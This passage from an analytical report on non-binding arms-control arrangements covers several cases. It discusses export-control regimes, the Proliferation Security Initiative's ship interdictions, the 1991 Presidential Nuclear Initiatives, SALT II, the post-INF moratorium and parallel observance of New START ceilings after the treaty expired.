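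According to Mondaq's *EU Updates Annex I To The Dual-use Regulation* (2026), EU states accepted the extra commitments "as participants in the Wassenaar Arrangement". The EU therefore still relied on Wassenaar membership to justify controls that Wassenaar as a whole had not adopted. Norway, which is outside the EU, is expected to copy the new list.

Governments that adopt separate controls can act without Russia's consent, but they lose some of the value of a common list. Exporters face different rules in different countries, and a buyer can look for the supplier with the loosest rules. If enough of the main producers adopt the same thresholds, the result will resemble COCOM's lists without its veto over individual sales.

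### Groups without a full secretariat

The Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological goods, has its secretariat inside Australia's foreign ministry, and Japan's mission in Vienna is the point of contact for the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Both groups still update their lists. According to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*, the EU's latest revision included decisions that each group made in 2025. The Australia Group's rules now require a licence for machines that can make DNA chains longer than 500 bases, down from 1,500. Russia is not a member, and in June 2026 the participants discussed their concerns about its chemical and biological activities, according to the chair's statement (Australia Group, 2026). The Nuclear Suppliers Group has both Russia and China as members and still agreed on changes.

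These cases suggest that what a group can agree on depends more on its membership and subject matter than on the size of its staff. Wassenaar's secretariat can keep records, prepare meetings and help outsiders use the lists while two member states are at war. But it can't give Russia and the Western members a common purpose or a reason to control the same new technologies. COCOM's members had a common purpose for four decades, and they managed with a much poorer office.

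## The Proliferation Security Initiative

The United States and ten other governments set up the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) in 2003. Its participants promise to help stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the missiles that could deliver them, and related materials. The PSI deals with goods already in transit, whereas export controls refuse a licence before goods leave the country. It has no treaty, headquarters or common budget, yet 116 states have endorsed it.

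The initiative grew out of a failure to stop a missile shipment. In December 2002, after a tip from American intelligence, a Spanish warship stopped the *So San* on its way from North Korea to Yemen. Boarding was lawful because the ship showed no flag and the North Korean registry listed no vessel of that name. Hidden on board were 15 Scud-type missiles and 15 warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018), which refers readers to Susan Koch's detailed 2012 history. But no law allowed Spain or the United States to seize the cargo, so they let the ship go. Belcher's *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (2011) adds that they also released it because the United States valued Yemen as a partner against terrorism and accepted its assurances about how it would use the missiles.

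### What the eleven founders promised

American officials settled for a promise to make fuller use of existing law rather than trying to change it. John Bolton, the under secretary of state who led the effort, apparently favoured boarding suspect ships on the high seas without permission, in the hope that the practice would become accepted, but other American officials and most of the partners strongly opposed this. Amending the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea might have reopened a text that took decades to negotiate, and the United States had not ratified it.

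President George W. Bush announced the initiative in Kraków on 31 May 2003, before anyone had written the rules. Belcher calls it a "bluff" at that stage, meant to deter smugglers at once. The United States had invited only governments that it expected to agree: Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal and Spain. On 4 September they published a Statement of Interdiction Principles, about a page and a half long, with four undertakings:

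- to take effective measures, alone or together, to stop transfers of such weapons, their delivery systems and related materials to or from states and groups "of proliferation concern"
- to speed up the exchange of information about suspect shipments
- to strengthen their own laws and, where necessary, international law
- to take specific action against suspect cargoes, which includes boarding their own ships and "seriously" considering requests from other participants to do so

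Everything participants did under the initiative had to be consistent with national and international law. The founders discussed naming the countries they had in mind, chiefly North Korea and Iran, but the talks became so difficult that they left the targets open. This gave them flexibility and let each government decide for itself whom the promise covered.

The text's lack of legal force helped the partners reach agreement. At the third meeting, France wanted more references to international law and more time. Bolton replied that the partners could easily change a non-binding text later, although he had no intention of changing it. He also reminded the delegates that their heads of government had already agreed to the idea. He said that any state unhappy with the text could leave, but none did. The negotiation took about three months, compared with two to eight years for the arms treaties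 in Lipson's list.

### Experts, exercises and boarding agreements

An Operational Experts Group of 21 states does much of the work a secretariat might do. Its military, customs, police, intelligence and legal officials plan exercises and discuss practical problems. Full political meetings are rare. The Arms Control Association's *Proliferation Security Initiative* lists only two in the 2010s, a tenth-anniversary meeting in 2013 and a smaller one in 2016. Another high-level meeting followed in 2023.

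Six countries take turns hosting a yearly exercise in the Asia-Pacific region, usually for one year at a time, and since 2014 they have missed only 2020. A government announces the next exercise before the current one ends. The Helsinki participants kept their process going in a similar way before they had a permanent staff.

The Proliferation Security Initiative's record-keeping has suffered because it has no secretariat. Eight notices about regional meetings on its *PSI Statements and Press Releases* page are all dated 14 November 2025, though some of the meetings were held in 2023.

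The United States supplemented the initiative with legally binding bilateral *ship-boarding agreements*. Many merchant ships fly a *flag of convenience*, the flag of a country that registers foreign-owned ships and often regulates them lightly. Between 2004 and 2010, the United States signed agreements with 11 such countries, including Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which have the three largest registries by tonnage. The agreements average about 11 pages and settle questions the initiative's founders had avoided, such as when boarding parties may use force and who pays for damage. Britain considered negotiating its own agreements but decided the American ones would be enough.

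Belcher thinks it mattered that the non-binding text came first. The founders could trust one another to keep a short political promise, which the United States then used as the basis for binding terms with governments whose cooperation was less certain.

### How officials stop a ship

Suppose American intelligence learns that a Panamanian ship is carrying centrifuge parts, declared as pump components, to a country with a secret nuclear programme. On the high seas, a foreign navy has no right to board a ship just because it suspects weapons trafficking. The Americans need consent from Panama, the *flag state*, so they contact the office designated in the boarding agreement. Panama typically has two hours to refuse. Without the agreement, the Americans would first have to find someone with authority to decide, which might give the crew time to destroy evidence.

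Permission to search a ship does not necessarily include permission to take its cargo. The Americans may therefore prefer to ask the shipping company to divert to a cooperative country, or wait until the ship calls at one. That country, the *port state*, can apply its own law, and its customs officers can open the container, compare the contents with the declaration and check the export and transit licences. The Congressional Research Service calls this the "broken tail-light scenario" because officials look for any lawful reason to hold the shipment, like police who stop a car over a minor fault.

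If the port state's law bans the parts or penalises the false declaration, customs can seize the container and prosecutors may bring a case. If it does neither, the officers may have to release the cargo, as the Spanish did with the missiles. UN sanctions give them firmer grounds for seizure when the destination is North Korea or Iran. After a seizure, the port state has to store or destroy the dangerous goods, and the Arms Control Association has suggested reimbursing countries for the cost.

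Officials still cannot use the initiative to stop government ships or aircraft. For example, they could not have used it to stop the Pakistani military transport plane that reportedly collected missile cargo in North Korea in the summer of 2002.

The Congressional Research Service points out that the initiative might not have changed the *So San* case either. The Spanish navy already had the right to board and had cooperated immediately, but it lacked a legal reason to keep the missiles, and the Principles did not create one.

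### How many shipments did it stop?

In 2005 US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice credited the initiative with 11 interdictions in nine months. In July 2006 Robert Joseph, Bolton's successor, said it had played a key role in stopping more than 30 shipments, including exports to Iran's missile programme. By 2009 the credited total was at least 50, according to CSIS's *Counterproliferation Strategy & the Proliferation Security Initiative*. Governments have published very few details, so outsiders can't check the totals or learn how often a participant refused to help.

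Valencia (2006), in *The Proliferation Security Initiative in Perspective*, argued that even the official numbers were unimpressive. He compared 12 interdictions in three years with an average of 65.5 nuclear trafficking incidents a year in a Stanford database. This comparison is weak, because an incident in such a database need not be a shipment that a navy or customs service could have stopped. His much stronger objection is that governments were already intercepting such cargoes before 2003. Nobody has published a comparable count for those years, and a rise could also reflect more smuggling or better intelligence.

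The best-known case, the interception of the *BBC China* in October 2003, has the same problem. The German-owned ship was carrying Malaysian-made centrifuge parts from Dubai towards Libya. The United States reportedly asked the owner to divert it after it had passed through the Suez Canal, and officials searched it in the Italian port of Taranto. The find helped expose the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad, and American officials cited the find as a factor in Libya's decision to give up its weapons programmes.

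Belcher counts the seizure as the initiative's most publicised success, but John Wolf, then an assistant secretary of state, told *Arms Control Today* that it was a separate operation, and Valencia also thought the initiative was probably not responsible. The evidence supports them. The Principles were only a month old, the first boarding agreement had not yet been signed, and the seizure was reportedly part of an existing intelligence operation against Khan's network. Germany and Italy had both just endorsed the Principles, which may have made the request easier, but as close American allies they would very likely have helped anyway.

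A better example is the *Light*, a ship from North Korea that the United States suspected in 2011 of carrying illicit parts to Myanmar. It flew the flag of Belize, which had endorsed the Principles and signed a boarding agreement. Belize gave permission to board. The United States decided not to board for political reasons, but the ship turned back to North Korea. The arrangement produced consent, as intended, but by then Belize had made a binding agreement as well as a political promise.

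CSIS reports that Indonesia, which had long opposed the initiative, detained the North Korean coal ship *Wise Honest* in April 2018 and received information about the cargo's destination from an unnamed country. Governments can evidently share intelligence and stop a ship without endorsing the Principles.

### Why it survived changes of government

Supporting the initiative costs governments little. For the 2017 fiscal year, the US Congress allowed the Pentagon to spend $4 million on it from an existing programme. Smaller countries can take part for almost nothing. New Zealand's armed forces had three participants in the 2021 exercise, all online, according to the New Zealand Defence Force's *OIA 2026 5790 Exercise information* (2026).

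The promise also does not restrict the participants' own arsenals. The MTCR cost American drone makers sales, but no comparable industry loses money when a navy practises searching ships. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the reward for cheating (T) is therefore barely above the reward for cooperation (R). With T = 3.1, R = 3 and P = 1, a state keeps its promise if d is at least about 0.78, even when a breach would stay hidden for 12 periods. With T = 5, d would have to be at least about 0.94.

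Taking part can still harm a government's interests, as when seizing a cargo would anger a useful partner, but the wording allows it to decline. Valencia noted how much of the State Department's list of steps for participants consisted of phrases such as "if possible", "as appropriate" and "be willing to consider". A state that refuses a request may not have broken any promise, so the arrangement's long life is weaker evidence of compliance than it would be for a firm limit on weapons.

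Exercises give officials their own reason to continue with the initiative. Customs officers, lawyers and naval crews seldom work together across borders on a suspected nuclear shipment, and an exercise lets them learn in advance who can authorise what.

New laws gave states further uses for these contacts. In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges all states to maintain domestic controls on such weapons and related materials. The United States had wanted an explicit call to interdict shipments, but China objected, and the final text refers instead to cooperative action against trafficking. A 2005 protocol to a maritime treaty made it an offence to transport materials for illicit weapons by sea and set out a procedure for boarding ships with the flag state's consent. Only 13 states had ratified it by mid-2011, and the Arms Control Association later counted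 33. Belcher believes the initiative helped bring about these legal changes, but its influence on Resolution 1540 is hard to separate from that of the United States, which was pursuing both at once.

Resolution 1540 is legally binding, but the UN's work on it has still had administrative problems. UNODA's *1540er* (2026), a UN newsletter, reports that many Security Council members were calling that year for vacancies in the resolution's supporting group of experts to be filled promptly.

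Valencia wanted to bring the initiative into the UN and have a neutral body assess intelligence, fund operations and decide on interdictions. This would have addressed the complaint that Washington ran the initiative. Belcher warned that a formal decision procedure could be too slow to stop a moving ship and that a few participants might leave. In 2009, President Barack Obama called for a "durable international institution", but a year later his administration promised only a "durable international effort". The initiative has stayed informal under every president since.

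### Belcher's lessons for other promises

Belcher concludes from the case that non-binding agreements can be reached quickly and can prepare the way for binding ones, such as the boarding agreements. In her view, they suit problems on which governments already largely agree, and are a poor way to introduce a controversial new rule. She expects other powers to form their own coalitions of the willing on the same model, possibly without the United States.

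Non-binding texts such as the PSI's Statement of Interdiction Principles are harder to change than they look, because reopening one puts the original compromise at risk. But a government can substantially change its practice without changing the common text, as the United States did with its drone export policy under the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR).

Belcher argues that breaking a promise has worse consequences when heads of government are involved, and that an agreement can lose momentum when their interest fades. Bush could telephone another leader and remind him of his pledge. The initiative lost some high-level attention under Obama, but the exercises continued. Leaders seem to have mattered most in the first months, before officials had routines and contacts of their own.

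### Who stayed out

China, India, Pakistan, Indonesia, Egypt, South Africa and Brazil were among the important states that did not join the initiative in its first decade and a half. Several lie on likely smuggling routes. Egypt controls the Suez Canal, and Indonesia borders the Strait of Malacca. China and Pakistan have also supplied weapons or missile technology in the past. China and Indonesia questioned whether the initiative was legal, and pointed out that the United States had not ratified the law of the sea convention it claimed to respect. India has sent observers to the initiative's exercises.

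Some early sceptics later joined. Malaysia, where the *BBC China*'s cargo was made, endorsed the Principles some time after observing an exercise in 2007. Libya, where the cargo was going, was on the State Department's list by 2018. Russia joined in 2004 and became a member of the experts' group, though CSIS reports that it resisted extending the work to subjects such as the financing of weapons programmes. Russia has since obtained missiles or drones from Iran and North Korea, the two states the founders mainly had in mind.

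### Activity in 2025 and 2026

The initiative holds frequent meetings and exercises. The Australian Department of Defence's *Joint statement exercise Pacific Shield 2025* (2025) reports that experts from 26 countries took part in an exercise in and around Tokyo in December 2025, with ships from four countries and a mock search in port. In June 2026, more than sixty officials from 13 countries met in Oslo to work through hypothetical cases and discuss what to do with seized cargo. The US National Defense University's account of that meeting, *NDU Facilitates Counterproliferation Tabletop Exercise During Nordic-Baltic PSI Engagement in Norway* (2026), justifies the initiative as a way to make America safer and share the burden with allies, so a project begun under Bush is now defended in the language of a very different administration.

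New Zealand hosted the 2026 Asia-Pacific exercise, which brought 150 experts from 30 countries to Auckland (VOA, *뉴질랜드서 30개국 ‘대량살상무기 확산 차단 훈련’…대북 제재 결의 이행 강조*, 2026). New Zealand's navy practised stopping a suspect ship in the harbour with help from the US Coast Guard, Australian forces and New Zealand customs. Singapore is due to host the next exercise in 2027.

Participants also use the initiative to take political positions. Γαραντζιώτη (2026) reported on 2 October, in *ΗΠΑ και εταίροι της PSI δεσμεύονται για συνέχιση της εφαρμογής των περιορισμών*, that the United States and other endorsing states had issued a joint statement one year after the UN restrictions on Iran returned. According to the broadcaster i24NEWS, they promised to share intelligence faster and improve their ability to block transfers, and they backed an American sanctions campaign. Valencia's complaint that the initiative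 serves American policy still has some merit twenty years later.

This activity suggests that the initiative still works as a network for training and contacts, and has not survived only because nobody dissolved it. But there is little public sign of recent interdictions that depended on it, and some of the most visible work at sea happens under other authority. In 2026 a New Zealand frigate spent part of a three-month deployment looking for ships that evade UN sanctions on North Korea. The Maritime Executive's *New Zealand Conducts UN Patrol Targeting North Korean Sanctions Avoidance* reports that it covered about 180,000 square nautical miles and monitored seven vessels of interest. The navy described this as enforcement of Security Council resolutions, and the frigate's task was to report suspicious ships, not seize their cargo.

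## Nuclear cuts and ceilings kept in parallel without a treaty

Unlike participants in the Proliferation Security Initiative, who gave up no weapons of their own, the American and Soviet presidents each promised on television in the autumn of 1991 to give up thousands of nuclear weapons. They signed nothing. These pledges, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, are probably the largest set of reciprocal unilateral measures by any states. The two countries have also kept to ceilings from treaties that had not entered into force or had already ended, and Russia once offered to keep observing a ban that the United States was leaving. None of these arrangements had a secretariat, and most had no regular meetings, so they are a fairly clean test of whether reciprocity alone can sustain a commitment.

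### A briefing, a telephone call and a broadcast

On 27 September 1991 James Collins, who was running the US embassy in Moscow, briefed Mikhail Gorbachev on what President George H. W. Bush was about to announce, and apparently left him a written summary. Bush telephoned Gorbachev later that day to gauge his reaction. He also contacted NATO allies and Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, which was still a Soviet republic. He then made the announcement on television.

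Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, think this preparation may have affected the result. In 1985, Gorbachev had written to President Reagan about a halt to nuclear tests only a day before announcing it publicly, and American officials saw the letter as propaganda.

Bush said the United States would act whatever Moscow did, but he asked for parallel steps. Gorbachev replied on 5 October in much the same way, with a call to Bush, a written summary and a television address an hour later. The exchange took eight days, whereas START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons they had signed that July, had taken nine years to negotiate.

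Some of the measures took effect almost at once. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2012) describes how bomber crews at 11 American bases taxied their aircraft away from the alert parking areas on 28 September. By that evening the United States had no bombers on alert for the first time in over 30 years.

### What each side promised

The main promises concerned *tactical* nuclear weapons, shorter-range weapons meant for use on or near a battlefield or at sea. No treaty limited them then, and none does now. The leaders also took some steps on long-range weapons, including intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs).

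| | Bush, 27 September 1991 | Gorbachev, 5 October 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-launched tactical weapons | Destroy all of them | Destroy artillery shells, tactical missile warheads and mines; store air-defence warheads and destroy some |
| Naval tactical weapons | Remove them from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft; destroy many and store the rest | Make the same withdrawals; destroy some and store the rest |
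| Alert | Stand down bombers and the ICBMs due to go under START | Stand down bombers and 503 ICBMs |
| New weapons | Cancel two mobile ICBM programmes and new short-range missiles for aircraft | Cancel a small mobile ICBM and a new short-range bomber missile; stop adding rail-mobile launchers |
| Other steps | Put strategic forces under one command | Do the same; retire three more missile submarines; cut below the START limits; halt nuclear tests for a year |

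Gorbachev also proposed that both sides destroy all their naval tactical weapons and remove nuclear bombs from front-line air units. The United States did not agree to either.

Bush announced a second round of cuts in his address to Congress on 28 January 1992. He limited the new B-2 bomber to 20 aircraft, cancelled the small ICBM and ended production of a new submarine missile warhead. Yeltsin replied the next day for Russia, by then an independent state. He reaffirmed Gorbachev's promises and gave figures for some of them, saying Russia would destroy a third of its naval tactical warheads and half of those for air-defence missiles and tactical aircraft. He also promised to end the development of nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles and destroy the existing ones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

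### Why both governments wanted the cuts

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials detained Gorbachev in Crimea and tried to seize power. The coup collapsed after three days, but for a time civilian leaders lost control of the nuclear arsenal. Bush and his advisers worried about who would command thousands of small, portable warheads if the Soviet Union broke up. A treaty would have taken too long. The exchange of pledges gave Moscow a public reason to bring the warheads home, and by May 1992 it had moved all the tactical weapons in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to Russia.

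Money mattered too. The US federal deficit had reached about $200 billion, and Bush asked his advisers whether the armed forces could do anything to save money. Many senior officials in Moscow doubted that the American offer was genuine, but expected savings may have persuaded some of them. A Soviet defence-industry official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles. According to the diary of Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev, the leadership also seriously considered giving up all its nuclear bombers, but the defence minister, a former air force officer, refused.

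Many of the weapons were also no longer useful. After Germany's reunification, a nuclear shell fired from western Germany would have landed on an ally's territory. The Gulf War had shown what precise conventional weapons could do. Some in the US Navy were already interested in taking nuclear Tomahawk cruise missiles off surface ships. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, told NATO's secretary general that one of the cancelled air-launched missiles was "a terrible program".

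Defense Secretary Dick Cheney was less enthusiastic because he and his staff thought that tactical weapons stationed abroad reassured allies. But Bush had clearly made up his mind, and he involved only a small group. Sokov and Potter write in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that he left the State Department out until the last moment, and that a similarly small Soviet team agreed for much the same reasons.

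The promises therefore probably did not cause all the cuts. Armies on both sides would probably have retired most of their nuclear artillery within a decade or two. The exchange made them do it sooner, and the timing was crucial in the Soviet case. It also got the US Navy to accept something that Washington had long resisted. Bush was taking up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier (National Security Archive, 2016).

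### How many warheads went

In July 1992 Bush announced that the United States had brought home all its ground-launched and naval tactical nuclear weapons from overseas bases and ships. It is usually estimated to have marked about 3,000 for destruction: some 1,300 artillery shells, more than 800 warheads for the Lance missile and about 900 naval depth bombs. These figures are fairly firm because Washington later declassified the size of its total stockpile, which fell from about 21,400 warheads in 1990 to about 11,000 in 1994. Koch wrote in 2018 that no other period saw so large a reduction in so short a time, although the initiatives explain only part of it.

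The Soviet figures are much less certain. Estimates of the tactical arsenal in 1991 range from 12,000 to almost 22,000 warheads, and neither the Soviet Union nor Russia has published a number. Russia later said it had cut this arsenal by three-quarters. If so, it eliminated about 9,000 warheads on the low estimate and more than 16,000 on the high one. The difference is more than twice the number of tactical weapons the United States is thought to have destroyed.

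Withdrawal is also easier to confirm than destruction. Neighbouring governments knew when the last Soviet warheads had left their territory. The United States paid for safer transport and storage of warheads inside Russia, but no American watched Russia dismantle its tactical warheads. In recent years the US government has estimated that Russia has 1,000 to 2,000 tactical warheads left. This suggests a very deep cut from any plausible starting point, though ageing warheads and lack of money may explain much of it.

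### The dispute over Russian fulfilment

In 2000 Russia's foreign minister told a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that all tactical nuclear weapons had been removed from Russia's ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. He said Russia had destroyed a third of its naval warheads and half of its warheads for air defence and tactical aircraft, as Yeltsin had promised, and had nearly finished destroying its ground-launched warheads.

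In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, a US assistant secretary of state, said there was considerable concern that Russia had not entirely fulfilled its commitments. The Russian foreign ministry replied that Russia had almost completely carried out the reductions, and that they were gestures of goodwill, not obligations. The Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy listed the initiatives among the commitments Russia was breaking.

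The American case is strongest on warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles. Gorbachev promised to destroy all of these warheads, and Yeltsin said Russia had stopped making them. But in 2023 Russia gave Belarus Iskander missiles, which it described as able to carry nuclear warheads, and announced that it was stationing tactical nuclear weapons there. Russia could argue that it had destroyed the warheads it had in 1991 and that nobody had promised not to build new ones, which would satisfy the wording of Gorbachev's pledge but hardly its purpose.

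*Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* presents the exchange as an alternative model for arms control. The model worked very well for fast, visible steps, such as taking bombers off alert. But it gave the two governments no way to settle disagreements, because they had not agreed on definitions, exchanged lists or scheduled meetings where they could question each other. Even if Russia had kept its commitments, it could have proved this only by voluntarily opening its warhead stores.

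### The return of the sea-launched cruise missile

Bush had promised that American ships would not carry tactical nuclear weapons "under normal circumstances", but he had not promised to destroy the Tomahawk warheads. Sokov and Potter report that civilian Pentagon officials insisted on keeping many of them in storage, and the United States did not decide to retire them until 2010.

Eight years later the first Trump administration proposed a new nuclear cruise missile for the navy. It cited Russia's tactical arsenal and said it might reconsider if Russia reduced that arsenal. The Biden administration tried to cancel the programme in 2022, but Congress kept funding it and then required the navy to have the missile ready by 2034.

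Developing the missile does not break Bush's promise, but putting it on attack submarines for routine patrols would, unless a president declared that circumstances were no longer normal. Even then, the navy would have gone without such weapons at sea for some four decades, under presidents of both parties. For most of that time the navy did not want them back, because nuclear weapons need special guards, training and inspections, and take up space that a captain could use for conventional missiles.

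### SALT II, signed but never ratified

The initiatives dealt largely with weapons that their owners valued less each year, whereas SALT II limited weapons at the centre of both arsenals. The treaty, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979, allowed each side 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, and this number was to fall to 2,250 by the end of 1981. A lower ceiling of 1,320 applied to missiles with several warheads and bombers with long-range cruise missiles. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote, and the Senate never held one.

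Ronald Reagan had campaigned against SALT II as "fatally flawed", but in May 1982 he said that the United States would not undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. Moscow took a similar position. The two governments had also kept to limits in parallel when their 1972 agreement on missile launchers expired in October 1977. Each announced separately that it would do so while they negotiated a replacement.

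Both sides gave up some weapons to stay within the limits. In 1985 a new American submarine, the *Alaska*, would have taken the United States over the limit on multiple-warhead missiles, so Reagan had an older submarine dismantled. The Soviet Union retired older missiles and submarines as new ones entered service. But it never cut its launchers and bombers to 2,250, as the treaty would have required had it entered into force. It kept about 2,500, so parallel observance amounted to a freeze near the existing totals.

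The limits suited verification by national technical means such as satellites, which can count silos, submarines and bombers. Satellite images don't show how many warheads a missile carries, so the treaty counted every missile of a given type as having several warheads once a side had tested that type with them. The two governments could also argue about compliance in private, through a standing commission set up under an earlier agreement.

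These arguments grew worse. The United States accused the Soviet Union of testing a second new type of ICBM when the treaty allowed only one, and of encrypting the radio signals from its missile tests. The Soviet Union replied that the missile was a modernised version of an old one. On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that he would base future decisions on the Soviet threat rather than the SALT limits. On 28 November the United States put its 131st B-52 bomber with cruise missiles into service, which took it past the ceiling of 1,320.

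By then the treaty would have expired even if the Senate had approved it, since its term ran only to the end of 1985. The United States had kept to the main limits for over seven years, more than five of them under Reagan, who disliked the treaty. He gave Soviet violations as his reason for stopping, and some of the complaints were valid. But he also wanted the bombers, and until 1986 he had stayed within the limits mainly by retiring old submarines that were costly to keep. The Soviet Union said in December that it would keep to the limits for the time being, and neither side went far above the old launcher totals.

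### Russia's moratorium on intermediate-range missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. On 1 February 2019 the United States announced that it was leaving because Russia had deployed a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729. The next day Vladimir Putin said that Russia would not station missiles of this kind in any region until American ones appeared there.

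NATO governments did not take the offer seriously. They said Russia already had several battalions of the 9M729, so a mutual halt would preserve its lead. Russia denied that the missile's range broke the treaty. In October 2020 Putin offered inspections of 9M729 sites in Kaliningrad in return for inspections of American missile-defence bases in Europe, whose launchers Russia suspected could also fire cruise missiles. The inspections might have settled some of the facts, but the United States and its allies did not accept.

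The United States had made no matching promise, so Russia's restraint depended on what the Americans built. The US Army had been free to develop such missiles since the treaty ended in August 2019. It took a launcher called Typhon to the Philippines in April 2024, and that July Washington and Berlin announced plans to station similar systems in Germany from 2026. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. On 4 August 2025 its foreign ministry declared that the conditions for the moratorium had disappeared and that Russia no longer considered itself bound.

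The moratorium had formally lasted six and a half years. Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian analyst who contributed to Bidgood and Revill's study, argues that it slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat, even though it failed. That is possible, but each side might have done much the same without any promise. The American missiles were not ready for most of this period, and the US Army sent the first launchers to Asia because it was mainly concerned with China. Russia had much less need of new missiles in Europe if it already had the 9M729.

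### The New START ceilings after February 2026

New START, which took effect in 2011, was the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. Each country could have up to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. In 2021 the two governments extended the treaty to 5 February 2026. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would keep to the central limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026).

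So parallel observance had partly begun before the treaty ended. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, and now data exchanges stopped too. In its last declaration, from September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. The US State Department judged in January 2025 that Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit during parts of 2024, but was highly confident that it had not done so on a large scale (Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*).

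On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that he proposed no verification. President Trump told a reporter that the offer "sounds like a good idea to me", but his government never formally answered it. Washington wanted a new and better treaty, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). The day after the expiry, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, argued that a treaty with only one nuclear power no longer made sense when the United States faced several, RFE/RL reports. He mainly meant China, whose arsenal is growing and which has never accepted such limits.

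For a few days it seemed that Russia and the United States might have an informal deal. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake agreement to do nothing drastic for six months. On 11 February Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Moscow would observe the limits as long as it saw Washington doing so (Isachenkov, 2026, *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*). Six days later Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said he knew of no gentlemen's agreement.

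It is not publicly known whether the two countries still kept to the limits in late 2026. In March, Stefanovich said that Russia's initiative still appeared to hold "to some extent". By July, Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, was saying that the United States had chosen an arms race after refusing to observe the limits voluntarily (Vedomosti's *Рябков: США выбрали гонку вооружений* (2026)). Stefanovich said in NSN's *Почему США впервые за 40 лет обновляют ядерное оружие* (2026) that the United States would probably enlarge its arsenal but had not yet decided to.

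Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026) reports that on 11 November Russia and its allies in the Collective Security Treaty Organization expressed regret that the proposal to preserve the status quo "was not implemented". This confirms that there was no mutual arrangement. It does not mean that Russia has exceeded the limits, and neither government appears to have publicly accused the other of doing so.

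There is some physical evidence on the American side. To comply with New START, the US Navy disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines. Howard (2026), in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*, a naval officer's argument for a larger force, still counted 20 working tubes per boat in October. Reopening the disabled tubes would add 56 launchers. The navy currently plans to have fewer tubes, since its 12 replacement submarines will have 16 each, or 192 in all, compared with 280 in use today.

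Many American and Russian missiles carry fewer warheads than they could. Adding warheads to them is quicker than building submarines, and satellites cannot detect it. Before the treaty ended, inspectors could open a missile's nose cone and count the warheads. Now each side has to rely on intelligence. Both have also lost the treaty's consultative commission, the regular channel for officials to raise doubts (NTI).

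Both governments have reasons to go slowly. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, told Michigan Public (2026) that Russia was short of money because of the war in Ukraine and not particularly interested in a larger arsenal. This restraint can end without anyone breaking a promise, and diplomacy has done little to make it firmer. On 1 October Putin said that he was ready for talks but had received no answer to his proposals (Vedomosti). On 20 October Ryabkov said that there was no bilateral dialogue, only occasional meetings at international events (Vedomosti). When Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they pledged dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)).

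### The four cases side by side

| | Reciprocity | Ability to check | Were the weapons still wanted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | Soviet reply in eight days, then a second round | Good for bombers on alert, poor for warheads | Mostly not in 1991; Russia later wanted some back | Deep cuts; dispute over what Russia kept |
| SALT II limits | Each side's restraint explicitly depended on the other's | Good for launchers | Yes, though old ones could go to make room | Largely kept for seven years |
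| Post-INF moratorium | None | Poor; NATO did not take up the offer of inspections | Yes, increasingly | Ended by announcement after six and a half years |
| New START ceilings after expiry | Offered by Russia, not accepted | Fair for launchers, poor for warheads | Uncertain; the US wants freedom to respond to China | No mutual commitment; observance unknown |

The initiatives achieved the most with the fewest formal arrangements because the two presidents were mostly promising to give up weapons they could spare. Neither side had much to gain in 1991 by secretly keeping its nuclear artillery. Once Russia had rebuilt its army and come to see NATO as a threat, it had more reason to want warheads for accurate short-range missiles, and the inability to verify the promises began to matter.

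SALT II is the more impressive test of reciprocity because both sides wanted more of the weapons it limited and deeply distrusted each other. Each could see most of what the other was doing and had something to lose if the other stopped observing the limits. The post-INF moratorium had neither advantage, yet it formally lasted only about a year less than American restraint under SALT II, so the length of a commitment is a poor measure of its effect.

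The launcher limits of New START resemble those of SALT II, and each government would probably notice within months if the other began to exceed them. The limit of 1,550 warheads is harder to check, like the pledges on tactical weapons. A country that decides to exceed the old ceilings can start with warheads, and the other may find out late. Either government may also suspect a breach that has not happened.

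## Moratoria on nuclear and anti-satellite tests

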